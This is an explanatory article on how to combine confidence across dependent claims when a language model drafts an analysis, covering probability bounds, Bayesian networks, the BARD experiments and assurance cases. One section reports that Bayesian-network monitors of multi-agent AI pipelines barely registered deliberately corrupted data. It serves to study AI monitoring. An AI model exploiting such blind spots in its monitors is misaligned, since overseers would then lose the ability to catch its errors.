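# Combining confidence across linked claims when an AI drafts the analysis

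## Why confidence in separate claims does not settle confidence in the conclusion

Engineers, doctors, intelligence officers and safety assessors write analyses, which are documents that argue for a conclusion through several claims, each either true or false. The author is seldom certain of any of them. Confidence is the degree of belief that a claim is true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who has to act on the analysis wants to know the confidence in its conclusion, or top claim. Finding it requires a combination rule, which is a formula or procedure that turns confidence in supporting claims into confidence in the claim they support. Several rules are in use, and they can give very different results from the same inputs.

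Language models now draft such analyses. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that plans a research report, searches for evidence, writes the text and attaches confidence scores to individual claims. Mistakes in AI-drafted analysis can be serious. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, produced using AI, that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military had begun making plans in response.

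### Three numbers and four answers

Suppose an AI drafts a report on a road bridge with a crack in one girder. The report concludes that the bridge will pass its load limit within a year, and it rests that conclusion on three claims:

- The sensor readings, which give the crack's present length, are right (confidence 0.9).
- The crack is growing at the stated rate (0.85).
- Growth at that rate, from that length, takes the bridge past its limit within a year (0.8).

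The bridge is invented, but its three confidences are the ones Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use in a worked example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They apply seven rules to these confidences and get answers from 0.55 to 0.997. Most of that spread comes from different views of how the claims relate to each other and to the conclusion. Much of it remains even when everyone agrees that the conclusion needs all three claims.

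Take the worst case first. The doubts, meaning one minus each confidence, are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The probability that at least one claim is false cannot exceed their sum, 0.45, so all three hold with probability at least 0.55. The true value sits at that floor when the doubts never coincide, so that at most one claim can fail at a time. At the other end, three claims cannot all be true more often than the shakiest of them is true, which caps the answer at 0.80. The cap applies when the failures nest: whenever the readings or the growth rate are wrong, the projection is wrong as well. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, derive both ends for any number n of claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ:

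max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ)

These are the Fréchet bounds, which assume nothing about how the claims relate. No formula can narrow the interval using only the same three numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) notes that the probability of "A and B" is not a function of the probability of A and the probability of B.

Most people multiply the confidences to get a single figure, here 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612. This product rule assumes that the claims are independent. Two claims are dependent when learning whether one is true changes the probability of the other. Independence is unlikely for the bridge because the growth rate comes from successive sensor readings. Anyone who learned that the sensors were faulty would also trust the rate less.

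The chain rule handles this properly. It multiplies the probability of the first claim by the probability of the second given the first, and then by the probability of the third given both:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose an engineer who accepted the readings would give the growth rate a probability of 0.89, and one who accepted both would give the projection 0.95, perhaps because the structural model behind it was fitted to the same sensor data. The probability that all three claims are right is then 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761. This rule is exact however the claims depend on one another, but it needs two judgments that the original three numbers do not contain. Those judgments must also be consistent with the original numbers. If the growth rate has probability 0.85 overall and 0.89 when the readings are right, it must have probability 0.49 when they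 are wrong. An engineer who finds 0.49 absurd should revise at least one of the probabilities that produced it.

An owner who closes lanes at a confidence of 0.7 would therefore close them after applying the chain rule, but leave them open after multiplying the separate confidences from the same report.

Modest dependence between claims is enough to produce this gap. For two claims with probabilities a and b, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the joint probability as ab + ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b)), where ρ is the correlation between the two being true. Multiplying the separate probabilities of the first two bridge claims gives 0.765, while using the conditional value gives a joint probability of 0.801. A correlation of about 0.34 accounts for the difference.

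Positive dependence of this kind makes the product too low, because multiplying counts the same doubt more than once. The product is still not necessarily a cautious estimate, since claims can also be negatively dependent and the individual confidences may be too high to begin with. Lin and colleagues point out that if a product of confidences turns out to be far too high, positive dependence cannot explain the error, and the individual confidences need checking.

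The problem grows with the number of claims. If each of twenty claims has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.36 if they are independent. If we don't know how they depend on each other, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95 (the Fréchet bounds).

### Whether a number already takes the earlier claims for granted

The product is also exact, even without independence, if each number is already conditional on the claims before it. Bloomfield and Rushby show this with an example from Barrett and colleagues, in which a developer must take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The three claims are that monitoring detects the attack within a day (0.48), staff update the safety case within five days of detection (0.81), and they take the system offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false (0.56). Each later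 figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the probability that all three succeed is the product, about 0.22. If the figures were unconditional and the dependence between the claims were unknown, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.48.

So 0.612 might be exactly right for the bridge, if the AI meant 0.85 as "given that the readings are right" and 0.8 as "given both". But nobody knows what it meant, and the wording of the prompt may not settle it. *LoRU* (2026), a paper on how a language model's uncertainty carries from one reasoning step to the next, reports an experiment that scored the same answer with and without the model's preceding reasoning in view. Confidence was higher with the reasoning in view in 63.7% of chains, and it shifted even where that reasoning contained incorrect information. A number that a model writes in the middle of a report is therefore probably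 partly conditional on what it has just written, which would make it unsuitable both for the chain rule, which needs a fully conditional probability, and for the Fréchet bounds, which need an unconditional one.

### Claims that must all hold and claims that each lend support

All of this assumes that the conclusion needs every claim, but some claims can instead provide separate support for it. Suppose the report also cites drone photographs and an inspector's measurement as evidence that the crack is growing. If either turned out to be worthless, the other would still count for something. Adding a claim that the conclusion needs can only lower confidence or leave it unchanged, whereas adding separate support can raise it. If 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 had been the confidence levels for three separate grounds with independent doubts, confidence in the conclusion would have been 0.997, the top of Bloomfield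 and Rushby's range.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from pure logic, an argument with four premises whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Adding them up, as the lower Fréchet bound does, allows the conclusion an uncertainty of up to 9/11. But the conclusion doesn't need the 4/11 premise, and it needs only one of the two 2/11 premises. Weighting each premise by how essential it is lowers the limit to 3/11. Deciding what role a claim plays affects the result more than deciding whether to assign it a confidence of 0.8 or 0.85.

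Philosophers of argument call the two patterns linked and convergent, and they have no agreed test for telling them apart. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, call the distinction crucial but say the problem of applying it is unsolved. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, still finds the boundary ambiguous. An AI drafting an argument picks one pattern or the other each time it chooses between "because" and "moreover", usually without comment.

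The bridge could also pass its limit for a reason the report never mentions, such as a new fleet of heavier trucks. If the three claims are sufficient but not necessary for the conclusion, the probability that all three hold is only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, and the 0.80 cap no longer applies. King and colleagues try to avoid this by instructing the model to split each claim into parts that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, but the graphs their models drew did not fully meet that standard.

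### What the inputs have to be like

The discussion so far has treated 0.9 as a probability. This is justified only if the author is calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. A calibrated author who writes 0.9 beside a hundred claims is right about roughly ninety of them. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability of confidence scores to rank true claims above false ones. An author who knows that 73% of claims of a certain kind are true, and writes 0.73 beside every one, is perfectly calibrated, but the scores have no discrimination because they are all the same.

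King and colleagues tested confidence estimates for AI agents on software repair tasks. One baseline method used the probability that a second language model assigned to the agent's final action. Its scores averaged 0.69, close to the agents' 73% success rate, and its calibration error was only 0.10. But given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher just 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Asking a model for its confidence ranked the success higher 66% of the time, but had a calibration error of 0.18. A rule for combining confidence across claims needs scores that are calibrated, so that the result is a probability, and that also discriminate, so that weak claims can be told apart from strong ones.

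Even when the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, the product of those confidences can be miscalibrated for the conclusion. Lin and colleagues prove this with an example in which two steps both succeed if the same fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated, but the product is 0.25 and the true chance that both succeed is 0.5. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the confidences are still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the true chance that both succeed is zero.

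A confidence number also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is in the world itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of how many sensors fail during a mission, and for the bridge it could be how heavy next winter's traffic will be. Epistemic uncertainty is in our knowledge of the world, such as whether the evidence for a claim is really conclusive, or whether anyone checked the bridge's strain gauges after installing them. The owner can test the gauges but can only leave a margin for the traffic, and a confidence of 0.8 does not show which remedy is needed.

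When claims are combined, it also matters how many of them a single problem can affect. Heavy traffic threatens only the projection, but a bad gauge threatens the readings, the growth rate calculated from them and the model fitted to them. The gauge is a shared source, meaning a document, sensor, assumption or model on which several claims rest. Shared sources are probably the most common reason why claims in a real analysis are dependent, and they are easy to miss because each claim looks fine when read alone.

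### When one AI writes the claims and the confidence

People usually divide the work of an analysis like this. A technician vouches for the sensors, a materials engineer for the growth rate, and a structural engineer for the projection. Then a reviewer who wrote none of it looks for gaps. They can share mistakes too, but each has a separate chance to notice one.

An AI that drafts the whole report supplies the numbers, the structure of the argument and the list of stated doubts. If it misread the units in the sensor log, its confidences would be too high, and no claim or stated doubt would concern units. The model is therefore a shared source behind every claim in the report. Errors within a single model's reasoning tend to cluster. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyzes, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one.

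King and colleagues built a system, already in use, in which a language model breaks the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A language model then scores each smaller claim, and the program multiplies the scores. They warn that the breakdown may be incomplete and that the model may miss dependencies or misread the evidence. Readers may be unable to detect any of these faults from the final number.

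A score between 0 and 1 is not always a probability. In Yuan and colleagues' agent, the score reflects how well the evidence gathered so far supports an intermediate conclusion, and they state that it does not directly estimate the chance that the final answer is right. Multiplying such scores has no justification in probability theory. The scores are also hard to check, because an open-ended report has no answer key to compare them with. *DualStake* (2026), which adds confidence scores to each step of a research agent's search, notes that calibration for such agents has had relatively little attention.

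Anyone using an AI's draft therefore has to ask whether its confidence levels are meaningful, whether its claims are really separate, and whether its argument is complete and can be checked. Five established approaches to combining confidence lead to different answers.

Bayesian networks represent the claims as variables in a graph, each with a probability table that records how it depends on others, and use these tables to compute confidence in the conclusion. In an assurance case, engineers set out a structured argument that a system has some property, such as safety, and look for defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument). Numbers are optional. Evidence grading, which in medicine mainly uses a scheme called GRADE, sorts evidence into ordered categories by published rules, without multiplying anything. Intelligence analysts state the likelihood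 of an event separately from their confidence in the basis for that judgment, and write down the assumptions behind both. Calibration against known outcomes treats the AI's number as a raw score and uses a record of past hits and misses to estimate how often claims with that score are correct.

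## Bayesian networks: model the dependencies and compute

For the three bridge claims, the chain rule gave 0.761 and the product rule gave 0.612, but the chain rule needed two extra judgments about dependence. Supporters of Bayesian networks think anyone who wants a single number should make such judgments openly, because every rule that produces one assumes something about dependence.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl described these networks, with their graphs and probability tables, in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a tool for building such networks, gives the main argument for using them. The tables can hold only probabilities that are consistent with one another, and the software computes their consequences exactly. So if the arrows and tables are right, everything computed from them is right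 too.

*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), from the same research project, compares a network to a calculator. A network works out what people's beliefs imply, which people are bad at doing in their heads, but it doesn't make those beliefs true. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, who apply networks to legal evidence, gave an example in 2000. People tend to lose confidence in a "not guilty" verdict when they hear that the defendant has a similar earlier conviction. But the police may have charged the defendant because of that conviction, and a network can include that possibility.

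### Nodes, arrows and tables

Suppose the bridge owner asks whether the crack is growing at all. Five variables matter: whether the crack is growing (G), whether the sensor is sound (S), the sensor's reading (R), and the contents of a maintenance memo (M) and a contractor's letter (L). The memo and the letter both restate the same sensor reading.

Each variable is a node. An arrow from one node (the parent) to another (the child) means that the child's probability depends directly on the parent's state. The arrows must not form a loop. Here, arrows run from G and S to R because the crack and the sensor's condition both affect the reading. Arrows also run from R to M and L. A node without parents needs one probability. A node with parents needs a probability for each combination of their states, so R needs four.

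Together, the tables determine the joint distribution, which gives a probability for every possible combination of states. Five two-valued variables have 32 combinations, so an analyst without a network would have to supply 31 numbers (the last one follows, because they add up to 1). The network splits the joint distribution into one factor per node:

P(G, S, R, M, L) = P(G) × P(S) × P(R given G and S) × P(M given R) × P(L given R)

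Specifying this network takes only ten numbers. In any Bayesian network, the joint probability is the product of each node's probability given its parents, which is the chain rule with the irrelevant conditions removed. The full chain rule would use the probability of the letter's contents given the crack, the sensor, the reading and the memo, but once the reading is known, the other three don't change that probability.

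Each arrow that the analyst leaves out reduces the work, but is also a claim about the world. Leaving out an arrow between the memo and the letter means treating them as independent given the reading. When the reading is unknown, they are still dependent, so anyone who finds "growing" in the memo should expect to find it in the letter too. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, warn that people often confuse conditional independence with unconditional independence.

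The same method works for the original three claims. When the tables for the growth rate and the projection use the conditional probabilities from the chain-rule example, the network returns 0.761 again.

### One sensor, two reports

Before seeing any reading, an engineer gives crack growth a probability of 0.3. The sensor is sound with probability 0.9. A sound sensor reads "growing" with probability 0.9 if the crack is growing and 0.1 if it isn't. A faulty sensor reads "growing" half the time either way.

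The sensor now reads "growing". To update, the software keeps the combinations of states that fit this evidence and rescales them to add up to 1:

- If the crack is growing, this reading has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.
- If the crack is not growing, it has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14.
- Growth and this reading occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.258, and no growth and this reading with probability 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.098.
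- Given the reading, growth therefore has probability 0.258 ÷ (0.258 + 0.098), or about 72%.

The likelihood ratio of the reading is 0.86 divided by 0.14, so the reading is about 6.1 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds of growth, 3 to 7, by this ratio raises them to about 2.6 to 1.

An analyst who treats the memo and the letter as independent multiplies the odds by 6.1 twice, which gives about 16 to 1, or 94%. In the network, the letter has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the reading is known, so the probability stays at 72%. The extra 22 percentage points come entirely from counting the same number twice because someone copied it into a second document.

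With two separate sensors, 94% would have been correct. The same probabilities support several answers, depending on where the second report comes from:

| Source of the second "growing" report | Probability that the crack is growing |
|---|---|
| The first reading, copied | 72% |
| A new reading from the same sensor, if a faulty sensor always repeats itself | 85% |
| A new reading from the same sensor, if a faulty sensor reads at random each time | 90% |
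| A reading from a second sensor with independent faults and errors | 94% |

Evidence about an effect also changes the probabilities of its causes, against the direction of the arrows. After one "growing" reading, the probability that the sensor is sound is 86%. If an inspector then measures the crack by hand and finds no growth, that probability falls to 64%. If instead a technician tests the sensor and finds it faulty, the probability of growth falls from 72% back to 30%, because a faulty sensor's reading is not evidence about growth.

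Nicholson and colleagues illustrate a similar pattern with a drug test. A swimmer has a 1% prior probability of doping, and the test has a 2% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate. One positive sample raises the probability to 32%, and a second raises it to 96%. Then the swimmer's doctor confirms that she takes a medicine that can trigger a positive result. Because the medicine could have caused both positives, the probability drops to 49%, an effect called explaining away. The 96% also assumes that no other common cause, such as a laboratory mix-up, affected both samples. The software cannot account for a cause that nobody has included in the network.

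A bare number doesn't allow this kind of revision, because someone who receives only "72%" cannot tell that it should become 30% if the sensor turns out to be faulty. *LProp* (2026) argues that when AI agents pass a confidence score from one step to the next, the score leaves out the alternatives that a later step would need to revise the earlier judgment.

### How people reason through an uncertain step

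Schum spent much of his career on what he called cascaded inference, in which a report supports an event and the event supports a conclusion. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, derived likelihood ratios for agreeing or conflicting reports from several unreliable sensors. The basic formula for a single report adds up two paths, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't:

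P(report given H) = P(report given event) × P(event given H) + P(report given no event) × P(no event given H)

It assumes that the hypothesis H affects the report only through the event. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, tested whether people reason this way. Twenty-two soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters read about two urns, one with more red balls than blue and the other with the proportions reversed. The experimenter would toss a coin to pick an urn and draw from it, and an informant of known reliability would report the colors. The soldiers then gave the odds on the more likely urn.

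Suppose the urns are 90% red and 90% blue, and an informant who is right 60% of the time reports one red ball. That report has probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 from the red urn and 0.42 from the blue one, so the odds favor the red urn by only about 1.4 to 1. But 20 of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analyzed described working out the odds as if the report were reliable and then multiplying by the reliability, which here gives 9 × 0.6, or 5.4 to 1. This method ignores the chance that the informant saw blue and reported red, so it would still give 4.5 to 1 if the informant were right half the time and the reports were worthless.

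The soldiers' answers fit this description fairly well. Multiplying each soldier's odds for a perfectly reliable informant by the reliability accounted for 67% of the variation in their other answers. The correct calculation accounted for about 10%.

Unreliable reports of rare events are especially easy to overrate. Suppose crack growth is four times as common on bridges with bad steel as on other bridges. A "growing" reading from a perfect sensor would multiply the odds of bad steel by four, whether the rates of growth were 40% and 10% or 4% and 1%. The sensor in the example would multiply them by about 2.0 in the first case but only about 1.15 in the second, where growth is rare and most "growing" readings are false alarms. Schum and Martin derive this effect of rarity for witnesses in court.

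Schum and Martin also ran an experiment on double-counting, in which twenty students at Rice University judged the evidence in twelve invented felony cases. The students gave one likelihood ratio for the whole case, then one for each witness, and finally 332 probabilities covering each link in the reasoning. Schum and Martin combined the detailed answers using their formulas and compared the results.

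In four places, two witnesses of similar credibility said the same thing. When students judged each testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness about as much weight as the first, despite instructions to consider linked testimony. The slope relating the second weight to the first ranged from 0.84 to 1.16, where 1 means equal weight. When the researchers computed the weights from the same students' detailed probabilities, the slopes fell to between 0.17 and 0.66. The students apparently knew that the second witness added less, but didn't account for this in their overall judgments.

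Similarly, in 57 of 120 comparisons, students ignored a witness who contradicted the previous one, or even counted the testimony as agreement, although their detailed probabilities pointed in the opposite direction. A student's overall judgment of which side the evidence in a case favored did not match the result computed from that student's own detailed answers 35% of the time.

The invented cases had no correct answers, so these results measure consistency, not accuracy. The researchers had also worked out the structure of each case in advance. The experiment is good evidence that people can supply sensible probabilities for a structure someone else has drawn, but it didn't test whether they would have drawn it correctly themselves.

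### The BARD experiments

BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi) is software in which people draw the structure too. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it to improve intelligence analysis. Delphi is a method of group judgment in which members answer alone and anonymously, then see each other's answers and revise their own. BARD users work through a problem in six steps: they explore it, choose variables, draw arrows, fill in probabilities, try out scenarios and write a report.

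*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020) tested a version without the group features. Twenty-nine people used the software, while 30 used Microsoft Word and general advice on reasoning with probabilities. Both groups worked on three invented intelligence-style problems, and outside raters marked their reports. The software users earned 48% of the available marks, compared with 32% for the control group. On questions that explicitly required a probability, they earned 48%, compared with 20%. The effect sizes were 0.85 overall and 1.62 on the probability questions, measured by Glass's delta, which divides the difference between the group averages by the control group's standard deviation. The software users had up to 3.5 hours of training, compared with 1.5 for the control group.

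A second experiment tested only choosing variables and drawing arrows. Participants rated structures that supposedly came from other members of their group and revised their own. The researchers had collected the other structures earlier, from similar participants, and chosen which ones to show. The participants' own structures improved, with effects between 0.5 and 1.3.

*Individuals vs. BARD* reports the test of the whole system. It began with 256 people, of whom 198 worked in 25 teams of six to nine using BARD. The other 58 worked alone with Google's office software. This control group also received lessons in calculating probabilities with pen and paper. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three problems:

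- a fairly simple one about smoking and cancer
- "Kernel Error", which involves explaining away
- "Cyberattack", in which pieces of evidence depend on each other

The BARD teams did better on all three, with effect sizes of 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4. IARPA had set an effect size of 0.25 as enough to justify further funding. On average, the teams earned 41% of the marks and the individuals earned 17%.

These are large effects, but they don't isolate the value of a network. The experiment compared teams with BARD to individuals without it, so part of the advantage may come from teamwork. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they lacked the resources for a third condition of teams using ordinary software. The effects were about twice as large as in the experiment without groups, mainly because the control group did worse. The teams' 41% was lower than the 48% that individuals had earned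 with BARD, although the participants and conditions differed. About half the participants dropped out before the end, at similar rates in both conditions.

The Cyberattack result matters most for combining linked claims. The problem had two parts, and the researchers expected BARD's advantage to grow in the second, which introduced the dependent evidence. The teams using BARD were ahead in both parts, but their advantage didn't grow detectably, so this experiment gives no sign that networks helped more with dependence than with the rest of the problem.

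It also did not test where the probabilities come from, because the problem statements supplied them. IARPA planned its own trial of BARD and three other systems, but so many unpaid volunteers dropped out that the trial ended early without usable data. In *BARD*, the journal version of the method paper, Nyberg, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) limit their claim to "suitable problems".

### Too many numbers, invented numbers and missing arrows

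A common complaint is that Bayesian networks need too many probabilities. A node with ten two-valued parents needs 1,024, more than anyone can estimate carefully. Supporters reply that analysts can often replace these estimates with a simple rule. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* gives the example of a journey that traffic alone delays 90% of the time and rain alone 60% of the time. If the two act separately, the chance of a delay with both is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96, so no one has to estimate it. This "noisy-OR" rule needs only ten numbers for ten causes, but it works only if the causes act separately, which is one more assumption about dependence.

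Kevin Korb and Ann Nicholson recommend keeping the graph small as well. They suggest starting with a few nodes around the variable of interest and adding a few factors at a time, checking the model at each stage. Fenton and Neil offer reusable patterns, called idioms, for common kinds of reasoning. Software can also learn the tables, or even the arrows, from data, but an analysis of a single bridge or foreign government seldom has enough.

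A more serious objection is that the numbers are invented, and exact arithmetic makes them look more reliable than they are. Graydon and Holloway have raised related doubts about calculated confidence in safety arguments. The usual reply is that the analyst can change each number and see how the result changes. In the sensor example, lowering the probability that the sensor is sound from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the 72% to 60%. Lowering the prior probability of growth from 0.3 to 0.1 instead reduces it to 41%. A bad prior can therefore distort the result more than counting the sensor twice. By changing the numbers, the owner at least learns which one deserves more work.

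This reply is only partly convincing. Varying the numbers shows how much each one matters, but it doesn't provide better ones. The calculator comparison has the same limit, since a calculator can't correct wrong inputs. When a language model fills in the tables, they can be consistent and still wrong. *Individuals vs. BARD* lists having participants estimate the probabilities themselves among the main things left to test.

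The arrows can also be wrong, particularly if someone copies them from the layout of a written argument. In an argument about the bridge, three supporting claims would each have a line to the conclusion. Turning those lines into arrows produces a network that treats the three claims as independent and omits the gauge that could make all three wrong. If the conclusion requires all three, the network returns 0.612, the same as the product rule, even though it looks like a model of dependence.

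Arguments and causes also tend to run in opposite directions. In an argument, the memo and the letter support the claim that the crack is growing, so the arrows run from the documents to the crack. The table for the crack must then contain the probability of growth given both documents, which is the number the network was meant to compute. In the causal version, the arrows run from the crack to the reading and then to the documents, and the network computes that probability from facts about the sensor.

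An analyst can look for missing arrows by checking each pair of claims for dependence, but twenty claims make 190 pairs. It is probably quicker to list the documents, instruments and assumptions behind the claims, and to add a node for each one that several claims share.

### Monitoring a chain of AI agents

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) uses a Bayesian network to monitor AI agents that estimate insurance risks. One agent prepares the data, another builds a predictive model, a third reviews their work and a fourth explains the result. A central program passes work between them.

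The network has a node for the success of each stage. To get a node's probability, the system first averages the log probabilities that the language model gave to the tokens it wrote. A fluent mistake can score well on this measure, so a function fitted to earlier runs converts the average into an estimated chance of success. The final node's parents are the model, its review and the explanation. Its table gives the whole workflow a 0.99 chance of success if all three succeed and 0.01 otherwise. In one example, most stages had a certainty of around 80%, and the whole workflow had 55%.

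The result responds to randomness. With all agents on a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output less random, the workflow had an 87% chance of success. On the default setting it had 59%. Custers and Aslansefat then ran the system with three small language models, on the original data and on 20 versions that they had deliberately altered, for example by removing values or corrupting labels:

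| Language model | Workflow certainty, original data | Workflow certainty, altered data | Alterations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 90% |

The network's certainty hardly changed when the data were bad. With Qwen, a run on heavily corrupted labels scored 0.61, slightly above the average for the original data. Certainty was also highest for the model that missed the most problems. Custers and Aslansefat describe the network as a way to monitor how uncertainty spreads, not as proof that an output is correct, and these results support that caution.

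Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) tested such a network against known answers in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*. They used it to monitor a system in which one agent plans a search, another evaluates the evidence and a third writes the answer. They ran the system with two older OpenAI models on 200 questions from each of two question sets. The network's final node counts an answer as sound only if all three stages are sound.

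On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the network ranked right answers above wrong ones about 72% of the time, slightly better than the answering agent's score alone. Its calibration error was 0.11 to 0.14, about half that agent's. On StrategyQA, the network ranked answers worse than the answering agent's score alone, and its calibration error was almost 0.5 because it predicted far too many failures. The planning agent's score ranked answers worse than chance on this set, but the table for the final node could not give it less weight. The good calibration on HotpotQA may be partly luck, since the models got more of those questions wrong and a rule that predicts many failures fit them better.

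The insurance network also lacks a node for the language model. In each run, the same model wrote the data preparation, the predictive model, the review and the explanation. If it misunderstands what a column of data means, it can make the error when preparing the data and then approve it in the review. An arrow from a shared "model understands the task" node to each agent would represent this, just as the sensor node does for the bridge. Filling in that node's table would require a record of how often the agents had failed together, but the scores that the system collects describe each agent's text separately.

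## Assurance cases: state the argument, remove the doubts, then perhaps count

Often nobody has the records needed to fill in a Bayesian network's tables. Safety engineers usually start instead by writing out the argument as an assurance case (called a safety case when the conclusion is that a system is safe). Some then calculate a confidence in the conclusion, while others distrust any such figure.

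*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces safety cases to a British government committee of the 1970s. The committee found that companies followed rules prescribing particular precautions without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. A safety case instead makes the operator responsible for finding the hazards and showing that the controls are good enough. Oil companies, railways, carmakers and defense contractors now write safety cases, and someone else, often a regulator, decides whether to believe them.

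### Claims, evidence and side conditions

Suppose the owner of the cracked bridge wants to keep it open and asks an engineer for an assurance case. The top claim is that the bridge is safe to use until the next inspection. The engineer splits it into two subclaims, that the cracked girder will hold and that no other part will fail. Each rests on further subclaims or on evidence, so the argument forms a tree with the top claim as its root.

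Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a strict version of this method. It allows only six kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing it with one that is easier to measure. Evidence comes in through two steps. The first step uses the sensor log to support a "measured" claim, for example that the sensors recorded 2 mm of growth in a year. This claim is nearly certain because it only repeats the log. The second step leads from there to a "useful" claim, that the crack really is growing by about 2 mm a year. Most of the doubt lies in this step, and an author who writes only the useful claim can easily overlook it.

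A step can also have a side condition, or sideclaim, which must be true for the step to work. For the sensors, it might be that someone calibrated them after installing them. For the split at the top of the argument, it is that the two subclaims cover everything that could fail. A sideclaim is logically another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby list it separately because much of the remaining doubt in a case tends to be about sideclaims. Listing it also makes completeness an explicit part of the argument, so if the engineer forgot about heavier trucks, the mistake is in a written claim that someone has to support and a reviewer can challenge.

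### Confidence from removing doubts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt, which for the bridge might look like this:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. An inspector with a gauge measured 6 mm of growth, not 2 mm.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The sensors' batteries were failing for part of the year.
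- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The sensors sit on the outer face of the girder, and the crack may be growing on the inner face, so the log could be accurate and the claim still false.

People who write assurance cases tend to favor evidence for what they already believe. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) note in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that this bias has contributed to severe accidents. Looking for defeaters, preferably with help from outsiders whose job is to find faults, is meant to counter the bias. The engineer then investigates each defeater and, unless it turns out to be wrong, has to change the argument or repair the bridge.

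The goal in Assurance 2.0 is an "indefeasible" case, one where no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts always remain, and the author has to list them and explain why the risk they pose is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings from a tool that checks software automatically. People may have to review the warnings the tool can't settle, and they may make mistakes. Ten such warnings might be tolerable, but a hundred would not be.

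Engineers disagree about how resolving a defeater should affect confidence in an argument. Some think it only restores the confidence they had before anyone raised the doubt. Others think an argument that has survived a challenge deserves more confidence than one nobody has challenged. The second view seems right when someone really searched for the problem, since an engineer who looked for sensor drift and found none has learned something. But it leaves open how much confidence to add.

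Goodenough and colleagues proposed reporting the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, such as "10 out of 12". This isn't a probability, and it depends heavily on who wrote the list. An author who raises ten easy doubts and settles them all gets 10 out of 10, while a more careful author who adds two hard ones and can't settle them gets 10 out of 12, even though the second argument has been examined more thoroughly.

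An assurance case can also avoid numbers. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) labels every claim true, false or uncertain. A claim at the bottom of the tree counts as true or false only if the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the method behind it is sound. Otherwise, the case's author may treat the claim as an assumption if someone can enforce or check it. The labels then pass up the tree by the ordinary rules for "and" and "or", except that if the justification for a step is not labelled true, the claim above it is uncertain, whatever the labels of its subclaims.

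Their example is software that finds cracks in photographs. Tests show that it finds as many as human experts do in the same images. But the top claim is that it matches experts who inspect the structure up close, and they might see cracks that no photograph shows. Nobody has ruled this out, so the top claim is uncertain.

Weak points stay visible with this method, but it treats trivial and serious open questions alike. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think that nobody should accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty and that the label should prompt the argument's author to keep working on it. But an owner who must decide today whether to close a lane will want to know how large the uncertainty is. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

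### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in an assurance case. Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, reviewed twelve. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related ways of scoring belief, and one uses weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then set some inputs to extreme values to see whether the answer still made sense.

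For nine of the methods, they found inputs that led to implausible answers. The other three had no suitable test, because two came without an example that anyone could reproduce and the third's example didn't lend itself to variations.

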